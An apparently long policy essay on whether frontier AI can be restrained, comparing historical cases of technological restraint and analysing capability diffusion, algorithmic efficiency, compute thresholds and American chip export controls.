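In July 1974, a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, including some that could have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It relaxed them over the following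 years as experience suggested that the risks were smaller than feared.

Human germline editing has long been off limits in many countries. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries prohibit the practice by law. She also reports that researchers can now edit embryos far more precisely than He Jiankui could, by changing a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Most scientists still think it is too early to make babies this way, but the safety objection is weaker than it was, and this has attracted investors. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names four start-ups that hope to work in the field, one of which has closed. Another, Origin Genomics, hopes to collect enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban, according to NPR's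 *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons, but their spread has been limited. Four countries had them by March 1963, when President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Most other countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which they forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Kennedy was arguing for arms control and may have guessed high, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the treaty and its inspections. Still, many states that could have built a bomb have gone without one for more than half a century.

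Biological weapons show how a ban can fail without outsiders knowing. The United States gave them up in 1969, and a treaty banning their development and stockpiling opened for signature in 1972, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme soon after signing, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors who began to arrive in 1989, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

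The clearest failure is the American attempt to control strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The government classed it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls to which officials would hold spare keys, but few people wanted one. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program had already spread abroad over the internet, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years. That is true of the Clipper chip, but the government kept most of its export restrictions until 2000, and until then American companies sold foreigners deliberately weakened versions of their software. The controls delayed the use of strong encryption but failed to prevent it.

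### Mirror life

The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Human immune systems and antibiotics might fail against it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect it. In December 2024 a group of scientists set out these dangers in the journal *Science*. According to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been a principal investigator on a large American grant for research into mirror cells. Like her, many of the signatories were giving up work they had wanted to do.

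*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, though the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, in some cases as recently as 2019. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by scientists in Singapore for The Straits Times, reports that a UNESCO ethics committee has called for a moratorium and that in July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for making mirror organisms. No worldwide ban exists, and many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work. Scientists also disagree about how early the research should stop, because the steps towards a mirror bacterium include useful work on mirror-image drugs.

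Mirror life is an encouraging case of restraint, but an easy one. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, says scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years, so nobody yet has to give up something they can already do. The Singapore scientists see hardly any practical benefit in the organism itself. Campaigners writing for Think Global Health argue that self-restraint won't be enough, because it is hard to see who could stop a determined attacker once the technology works.

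### The cases compared

The table compares the cases with human cloning, which Barnett and colleagues discuss, and with AI. The entries are rough judgements, and some apply to only part of a case.

| Case | Substitute | Advantage | Scarce, visible inputs | Could others check compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Cutting emissions, at much higher cost | Huge for the world, modest for one country; within years | Partly: aircraft and particles | Yes, for large-scale use | Delay, now weakening |
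| Nuclear power | Coal, gas, renewables | Billions a year, over decades | Yes | Yes | Prevention in Italy, costly conditions in the US, little restraint in France |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials, months slower | Very large, within months | No | Yes, when a company seeks approval | Delay and conditions |
| Gene splicing | None for many uses | Large, within years | No | Partly, through funders | Short delay, then conditions |
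| Germline editing | Embryo screening, for most couples | Slow: one generation or more | Partly: embryos and clinics | Partly | Delay, with one famous breach |
| Human cloning | Other ways to have children | Slow: decades | Partly: eggs and clinics | Partly | Prevention so far |
| Nuclear weapons | An ally's weapons, for some states | Very large, immediate | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Mostly, with inspections | Prevention failed; limited spread |
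| Biological weapons | Other weapons | Uncertain | No | Hardly, without inspections | Failure in the Soviet Union |
| Strong encryption | Weak encryption | Large, immediate | No | No | Delay, then failure |
| Mirror life | Mirror molecules without the organism | Almost none | Partly: rare skills | Partly | Nobody has built it; too early to judge |
| Frontier AI | Older models or human workers, for some uses | Large, immediate | Chips yes, ideas no | Disputed | Undecided |

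### The substitutes objection

Barnett and colleagues have a good answer to the use of nuclear power as an example of restraint. A country without reactors can burn coal or gas, so it loses little by giving them up, and the case is weak evidence about technologies that have no substitute. Together with their point that the rewards of cloning come slowly, this implies that restraint holds only where a substitute exists or the gains take a long time to arrive. They see technologies like nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept, as the real test.

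Much of the table supports their objection. Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with coal. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. Encryption had no good substitute and was immediately useful, and the controls on it failed. Mirror life is a weak test of the objection because it offers so little to give up.

Geoengineering is only a partial example. Its rewards are mostly in the future, which helps explain why no government has deployed it. But this doesn't explain why there has been so little research, as AI Impacts observes, when small experiments are cheap and the knowledge could be very valuable. Cutting emissions is an alternative, but Heninger thinks doing it fast enough would cost far more.

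Challenge trials fit the objection less well. The pandemic was killing people every day, so the gains would have been immediate. Ordinary trials were a slower substitute, and if Heninger's figures are even roughly right, the delay cost more than American nuclear power would have saved in a decade. Barnett and colleagues had in mind substitutes that "work about as well for nearly as cheap". If a substitute that costs hundreds of billions of dollars more also counts, almost every technology has one, and we can no longer use the objection to predict which restraints will fail.

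Nuclear weapons support the claim about invention but weaken the claim about control. They offered an overwhelming advantage, yet efforts to stop their spread largely succeeded. A defender of the objection could reply that Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American weapons as a substitute for their own. That explains a good deal, but not South Africa, which had no such protector when it gave up its bombs. It also means governments can sometimes create a substitute by offering a rival or an ally something else in return for holding back.

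The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, so having a substitute isn't enough to ensure restraint. This doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who claim only that restraint needs a substitute, but comparing the two weapons suggests that they left out an important factor, which is whether outsiders can see the work. A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are produced in large, conspicuous plants where inspectors can measure what goes in and out. Biological weapons can be made with equipment that also makes vaccines, and the treaty banning them provided for no inspections. Encryption software was even harder to police, because anyone could copy it at home. Visibility explains these three outcomes better than the existence of a substitute does.

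### Which cases people count

Neither side's examples show how often restraint works, because both sides chose them for a purpose. AI Impacts searched for cases that looked like restraint. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists others that the group hasn't investigated, from fracking to airships to the use of nuclear explosions in construction, and some of these may not have been worth having. Barnett and colleagues chose cases where restraint failed. Besides encryption, they cite the Catholic monarchies that tried to censor the printing press and Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, whose designs smugglers carried abroad.

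Ideas that researchers quietly dropped are missing from both lists, just as they are from lists of multiple discoveries. Violations can also be hard to detect. In 1985 an observer might have counted the biological weapons ban as a success, although the Soviet Union was secretly violating it. Several cases are still unresolved. Geoengineering, embryo editing and American nuclear power all looked more firmly restrained in 2020 than they do now.

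A better test would be to list every technology that people have tried to restrain and count the successes. Without that count, the cases are only weak evidence about the odds of restraining AI.

### Where AI fits

AI has substitutes for some purposes. A company that can't get the newest model can use an older one or hire people. But nothing else offers the full automation of work that Barnett and colleagues expect. Mint's columnist adds that a broad pause, unlike the mirror life moratorium, would slow biology and other sciences that now depend on AI.

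The advantage from AI is immediate, and companies can keep much of it. When AI Impacts wrote its summary, Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and the group expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Its main doubt about the three case studies was that the restraints may have held because no powerful party stood to gain much by breaking them. Several powerful parties do stand to gain from AI, which counts against applying the case studies to it.

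AI's inputs are harder to control than the bomb's but easier than encryption's. The chips are scarce, as bomb material is, but the ideas and finished weights can travel over the internet like Zimmermann's program. Compliance is also harder to check than with a nuclear reactor. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear plant is recognizable, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. AI would resemble nuclear weapons in this respect if inspectors could tell these uses apart, and would be closer to biological weapons if they couldn't.

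AI researchers have tried to follow the biologists' example. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most advanced systems. Thousands signed it, but the laboratories carried on. Mint's columnist attributes the restraint on mirror life to five conditions: the biologists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous part of the work, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on the result, and the pioneers were willing to stop. He thinks AI meets none of these conditions and concludes that mirror life, though admirable as a precedent, is not one to follow.

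He is probably right about voluntary restraint by scientists. But nuclear weapons also fail most of his conditions, and governments still limited their spread through treaties, inspections and pressure on one another, even though states had staked their survival on these weapons and spent enormous sums on them. AI's failure to meet the five conditions is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that researchers will stop by themselves than to doubt that governments could stop them.

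The larger difference could be in what counts as success. AI Impacts notes that the risk from most past technologies grew with the amount built, so two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. Limiting such a technology makes people safer even if the limit is imperfect. A world with nine nuclear-armed states is probably much safer than one with twenty-five. But if a single superintelligent machine outside human control could cause a global catastrophe, limiting the number of builders to nine would not be enough.

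## How AI capabilities spread, and whether chips and data centres can be controlled

The argument's second premise is that knowledge of how to build a technology spreads. This is true of AI, and finished models and the equipment for making new ones spread too. A rival can read how a laboratory did something, hire the people who did it, download the model's weights, steal or imitate the model, or buy chips and train its own. Governments can close some of these routes, but for most of them it matters a great deal whether they act before someone has used the route.

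### Ways out of the laboratory

Publication is the oldest way AI capabilities spread, and it is how Google's transformer reached everyone else. The leading American laboratories now reveal little about how they train their best models, but nobody can take back a method that thousands of engineers already use. Secrecy also stops working once someone else has the same idea, and the history of multiple discovery suggests that this may not take long.

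Laboratories leave some of their knowledge unpublished, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Employees take this knowledge with them when they leave, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Governments could restrict such moves, but California, where many of the leading laboratories are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor. Even a strict rule would not affect people who have already left.

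A developer that releases a model's weights cannot recall them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can also no longer monitor how people use the model, ban anyone or improve its safeguards. Developers train many models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes the same point about GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind the best American ones. Weights can also leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them publicly.

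Better security can make it much harder to steal a closed model's weights, since they sit on machines that the company controls. Imitation is more difficult to stop. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied while using about 3% of the training compute. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. A company can look for suspicious accounts and hide some of a model's working, but it still has to show customers the model's answers, which they can use to train another model.

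Imitation may also work better for some skills than for others. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but much worse than the leading American models, and distillation may explain the gap. This may be because an imitator can learn only from the answers the original model gives, and American models refuse many requests for help with such tasks.

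A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, whereas a published method or a downloaded model can be copied and used in many places at once. Companies can get around a ban on chips by renting them abroad or buying them through middlemen. Still, a government that acts late can recover some control, because chips wear out and become outdated, and a rival who can't replace them falls behind. It can't recover control of a published method or a downloaded model in this way.

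### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on this score since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had put the average lag at three months, so by this measure the open models hadn't been catching up.

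Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing.

AISI's own study tested only cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than another model of about that age, which hadn't been at the frontier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the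 gap in these skills narrowed.

The gap may have widened again since. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's cyber index and was six to seven months behind. A model that far behind can still do damage. Epoch also reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

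These figures depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. This could be because developers prepare their models for tests they know. The post also acknowledges that private tests may overstate the gap, since private testers often reach open models through outside companies that may run them badly.

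The lag of a few months applies to using a capability, and most people who can use an open model couldn't have made it. The companies behind GLM and Kimi have large data centres and skilled staff. If they stopped releasing weights, or could no longer get enough chips, their users would keep the models they had but couldn't train better ones. A person with a single computer is further behind, though perhaps not by much. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year.

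### How fast the computing requirement falls

Capabilities also spread because developers learn to reproduce them with less computation. Estimates of the yearly improvement in this algorithmic efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because researchers have measured different things.

The lower figures mostly concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch's figure with two others, including a guess by Amodei of about fourfold, and finds that they imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.

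Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the models' scores on 38 tests, and assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k ln F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much extra capability more compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with less compute, by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods. They put Δb at 0.297 a year for models at the frontier, which gives

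e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

so the requirement falls about sixfold a year. The result depends heavily on k. The newest Llama family alone implies a twentyfold fall each year and the one before it fourfold, and the full range runs from no improvement at all to fiftyfold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published the highest of these estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, the analysis takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then fits a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The figures include post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model with feedback and practice problems. The post predicts a 20-fold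 fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold. One commenter on the full post called this kind of estimate too high.

A catch-up rate describes how few resources followers need to repeat what somebody has already done, sometimes by learning from the leader's own model. It may differ from the rate at which new methods help the leader. In an essay for Epoch, Ho also warns about fitting trends to a handful of models, which has occasionally produced absurd estimates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. His own best guess is tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. He suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, so the term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading.

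The efficiency estimates can be compared with the measured lags. Epoch puts the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, much more speculatively, that of GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, although the two models score almost the same. Suppose that followers always have a tenth of the leader's compute and the same methods. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, as the Safety Report says it has, and methods improve sixfold, the combined effect is thirtyfold a year. The followers should then need

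ln 10 ÷ ln 30 ≈ 0.68 years

or about eight months to make up the difference. The lag that Epoch measured is half that. Perhaps the followers have more compute than Epoch thinks, or distillation gives them a short cut. The LessWrong post's correction for public tests would account for the difference by itself, though with inputs this rough the match could easily be luck.

### What happens to a legal threshold

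Suppose that a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a law requires developers to register every training run of at least that size. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after three years the same capability needs only

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for faster rates and shows how many chips it would take to finish the training in ninety days if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

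| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Chips needed to train in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 32,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,200 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 150 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | One chip, in about two weeks |

At any of the three positive rates, the law no longer covers the capability that prompted it. A government's other options depend heavily on the rate. A cluster of 1,200 chips is expensive and fairly conspicuous, so inspectors would have some hope of finding it, but nobody will find every individual chip. The last row is probably an exaggeration, because it takes a rate measured over about two years, among developers who could learn from those ahead of them, and applies it to ever smaller training runs.

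The threshold could be lowered as methods improve, but monitors would then have to watch more and more hardware, or watch a lot of it from the start, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also provide about 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year, so the cost of training such a model falls nearly fourfold a year. A threshold that fell fast enough to keep up would soon cover many harmless projects.

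A fixed threshold also catches more of the largest training runs over time, even as it misses the danger it was originally meant to catch. If leading developers keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year, they will use 125 times as much in three years, and their newest models will be far above the threshold.

This is why better methods don't simply erase the leaders' advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where every developer gets more from the same budget. The largest investor reaches a new capability first and has moved on by the time a smaller one can afford it. For example, a capability that would need 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times the threshold, would still need 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP if methods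 improved threefold each year for three years. A leader with 125 times today's budget could manage that, but hardly anyone else could, and the law would still apply to the run.

The leaders may also gain more from the same improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the kind of model that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If this holds generally, progress helps small developers less than the averages suggest. But the largest models in the study had about 29 million weights,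 thousands of times fewer than modern ones, and as Ho points out, the researchers had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

Government controls on large training runs could therefore affect who gets a new capability first and how soon, but as the capability gets older, they become steadily less useful for keeping it from everyone else.

### The case for controlling chips

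Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Girish Sastry and colleagues made the best-known case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large-scale AI work is detectable because of the equipment and electricity it needs. Chips are excludable, meaning that sellers can refuse to supply someone. Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, few companies can make the hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them.

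These properties could allow governments to see who is developing powerful AI and to influence which systems get built, by whom and when. Governments could still do this if some chips were smuggled.

The mildest measure is a reporting threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risks, and places extra duties on their developers. *What role can compute play in AI governance?*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes such thresholds as a way to pick out the systems that deserve closer testing. A threshold used this way can save regulators a lot of work even if it misclassifies many models.

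Export controls go further and stop certain buyers from getting chips at all. They depend on knowing where the chips end up, which location checks are meant to establish. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel no faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light would allow, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby unless someone has extracted its secret codes. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

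The most restrictive proposals limit how much computation anyone may use. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) recommends one limit on the compute used to train a model and another on the speed at which it runs. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. He doesn't fix the numbers, but he treats about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, as a possible boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. The speed limit would keep the most powerful systems from working too fast for people to supervise.

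Aguirre would introduce the limits in stages. The American government would first ask companies to stop training above the limit. Within a year, it would require them to register any training run above a hundredth of the limit. Manufacturers would build chips so that large clusters needed regular permission from a remote custodian, which could be the manufacturer itself. The custodian would report how much computation the chips had done, which officials could compare with the register. Eventually an international agency would receive the same reports and could refuse permission to a cluster that exceeded the limit. Aguirre notes that makers of phones and data-centre processors already lock and unlock their products remotely.

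He acknowledges that the rules would apply to smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster, and that in about a decade a good consumer graphics card might reach the speed limit. He adds that better algorithms could require a lower training limit or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant, and that people would object to the surveillance.

The second of these problems appeared quickly. Epoch estimates that by January 2026 several Chinese developers had produced models far better than GPT-4 while staying below 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2.5 used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A limit that Aguirre meant to hold AI near the level of early 2024 would apparently have allowed this progress. His proposal partly addresses the problem by also counting the compute behind any other model that a developer used as an ingredient,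 so a model distilled from a much larger one could exceed the limit. But regulators would have to trace where its training data came from, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Ways around the controls

Smugglers move restricted chips through companies in third countries, often with false paperwork. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its central figure. At the speed used in the table, 140,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, close to Epoch's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs on its list. In practice the smuggled chips are split among many buyers, so no single buyer could use them all. The estimate is still large enough to show that paperwork alone doesn't keep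 chips out, and its wide range shows how little anyone knows about where they go. Both problems form the main argument for location checks.

Efficient models are a more basic difficulty. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores about the same on Epoch's index as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Epoch estimates that Anthropic used eight times as much compute as DeepSeek. American developers can train models efficiently too. OpenAI used about as much compute on an open-weight model as DeepSeek did on R1, so a small training run doesn't always mean that a company couldn't get chips.

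More efficient training can keep even a frontier model below a compute threshold. If Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, OpenAI trained its flagship model of 2025 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the American reporting rule would not have covered it. The Safety Report also says that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. The access and performance effects imply that the newest capabilities may need the largest clusters, but those capabilities don't always come from the largest training runs.

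Developers can also spread a training run over many sites, which makes it harder to spot. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. By the rule of thumb for language models, this took

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

or about a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-5. Slow connections between distant machines are the main obstacle to going much bigger. A large company that splits a run between its own well-connected data centres is a more serious concern, and inspectors looking for one gigantic building could miss it. They would have a better chance if they counted chips, because dividing the work between sites doesn't reduce the number needed.

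The last way around a training limit is to use more computation after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, so its owner can get better answers by letting it work longer. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that all the models that advanced the frontier between October 2024 and late 2025 were reasoning models. A rule that counts only training compute does not cover this extra computation, although Aguirre's speed limit would restrict some of it.

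For one user, the extra computation can be very cheap. AISI put the cost of a long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But a company serving millions of customers, or a government running a hundred thousand copies of a model at once, needs many chips. Using more computation to run models therefore weakens training thresholds but may strengthen the case for export controls, which limit computing for both training and use.

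### What American export controls have done

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier. This proves that the controls failed, as critics claim, only if the aim was to prevent China from having capable models. If the aim was to slow Chinese developers down, the right comparison is with how they would have done with all the chips they wanted, which nobody can observe.

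There is some evidence of a shortage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the clusters it identified, and China about 15%. The data cover only a fraction of the world's clusters, and American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. DeepSeek itself said in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, and that the company planned to use more. This fits Epoch's estimates that most of the Chinese models on its list used around a tenth of GPT-5's compute.

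The lags are harder to interpret. On Epoch's general index, the open models, most of them Chinese, fell slightly further behind between October 2025 and May 2026, but on AISI's cyber tests they caught up by several months. A chip shortage could also have effects that such tests don't measure, such as limiting how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments its researchers can run. These studies support the view that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, but they don't show how much this delayed any particular capability. The measured gap of several months can't be attributed to the controls alone.

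American policy has also changed too often to provide a consistent test of export controls. In April 2025 the government effectively stopped sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then relented in July. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is about six times as fast as the H20, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department put this into effect in January 2026 by judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its conditions included independent testing in the United States and a cap on the number of chips sold to China at half the number sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

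Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Opponents reply that the chips let those developers train larger models and run more copies of them. Both effects could be real. Sales also depend on the Chinese government, whose officials in 2025 discouraged companies from buying even the H20 chips that the US allowed.

How well the controls work in the long run also depends on how soon Chinese companies can make comparable chips. Huawei already sells AI chips in China, but it can't make nearly as many as Nvidia. One reason is that the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Those machines took decades to develop, and for now they are harder to copy than any AI model trained on the chips they produce.

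## Whether research can be governed when its results cannot be foreseen

A government that counts chips can learn how much computation a company is doing, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. Often the company doesn't know either. This unpredictability is the argument's third premise, and the philosopher Karl Popper made the general case for it in his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, as far as it depends on new knowledge.

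Popper was attacking people who claimed to know where history was going, above all Marxists. He still thought economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions, and in the same book he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", which means making limited changes, comparing the results with expectations, and correcting mistakes.

His argument is also hard to reconcile with the view that AI is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues predict that companies will automate all human work, so they claim to foresee the result that matters most. The first and third premises can both be true only if the broad outcome is foreseeable but the details aren't. In that case a government knows roughly what to prepare for, but not when it will come or in what form.

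Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, which Russell retells, is a well-known case of a discovery proving an expert wrong. Rutherford was talking about experiments in which physicists fired particles at atoms. Few of the particles hit a nucleus, so the experiments used far more energy than they released, and he was right on that evidence. Szilard's chain reaction avoided this problem because, if an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, every reaction could cause two more. About eighty rounds of doubling would be enough to split a kilogram of uranium.

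Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium splits, and in December 1942 a team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Before then, Szilard patented his idea, got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret, and urged other physicists to stop publishing related results, with some success. Rutherford could hardly have foreseen the idea, but it gave Szilard nine years' warning of the first reactor. AI researchers may get much less warning, since they can sometimes turn a new idea into a product within months.

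David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, manufacturers began selling CFCs around 1930 as safe coolants for refrigerators. By 1974, when two chemists warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, people across the rich world were using them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987 and later phased them out, so late control can succeed, though manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes helped.

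Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes do less harm, rather than relying on better forecasting. For AI, this favours keeping a new model on the developer's own servers for a while before publishing its weights, because nobody can recall them after release.

### What forecasters can and cannot predict about AI

The overall rate of progress has been fairly regular. On Epoch AI's combined index of test results, the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Thirteen months at 15 points a year would bring the best score to

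150 + 15 × 13/12 ≈ 166

and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. This flatters the method a little, because Epoch calculated the 15-point rate from data that ran to December 2025. Epoch also found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so anyone extrapolating from earlier years would have expected only about half as much progress.

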